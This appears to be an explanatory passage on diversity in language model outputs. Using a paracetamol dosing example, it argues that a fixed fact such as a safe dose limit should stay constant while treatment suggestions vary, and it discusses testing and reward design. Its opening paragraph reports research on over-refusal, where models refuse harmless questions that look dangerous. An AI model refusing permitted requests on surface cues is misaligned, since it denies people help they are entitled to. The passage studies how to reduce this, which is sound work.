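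A refusal can likewise be divided into a decision and its wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced a single stock refusal in the training data with 15 different phrasings, and the resulting model answered more of the harmless questions that look dangerous. Training only on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal sentence, worked even better. A fixed phrase may teach a model to refuse based on superficial cues, so a developer who wants uniform decisions may not want uniform wording.

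#### A medical example

Suppose someone with arthritis in one knee asks how to treat the pain and how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) is safe. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams a day. Reasonable treatments include exercise, physiotherapy, an anti-inflammatory gel, weight loss and a steroid injection. Three models each answer the question ten times.

| Model | Daily limit stated | Main treatment suggested |
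|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 grams, ten times | Exercise, ten times |
| Varied throughout | 4 grams nine times, 8 grams once | Five treatments, twice each |
| Varied by part | 4 grams, ten times | Five treatments, twice each |

The third model is the best. The narrow model gives a safe dose but may never mention a treatment that suits the patient better, and the second model could cause liver failure. Changing a 4 to an 8 in the dose barely alters the text, so a diversity score based on meaning would hardly distinguish the second model from the third, and an evaluator has to score the dose and the treatments separately.

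The dose limit should still depend on the patient, since someone with liver disease or a very low body weight may need a lower one. The model should give the same patient the same limit every time, however the patient words the question.

Most of the methods above would need changes to produce the third model. A higher temperature would vary the dose as well as the treatment. A refusal gate would not help, because a wrong dose is not a refusal. Soft Preference Learning would weaken the model's preference for the right dose along with its preference for one treatment. REDIPO and MoDA would rely on a judge or a reward model to detect one wrong digit in an otherwise good answer.

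Verbalized sampling could work if the prompt asked for five treatments and, separately, for one dose limit. Asking for five answers, each with its own dose limit, would be riskier. If each answer had an independent 1 percent chance of stating the wrong limit, 4.9 percent of the lists would contain at least one wrong limit.

A developer could also build the distinction into the reward by giving every sound treatment the same score and any answer with a wrong limit a far lower score. In theory, this would nearly eliminate wrong limits without changing the balance between treatments. A simpler solution is for the software to take the limit from a drug reference and let the model write the rest.

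The two parts also need very different amounts of testing. A few dozen answers would show whether the model suggests a good range of treatments. A tester would need about 30,000 answers with no errors to be 95 percent confident that the model states a wrong limit less than once in 10,000 answers. The tester would also have to repeat the test with other wordings of the question.
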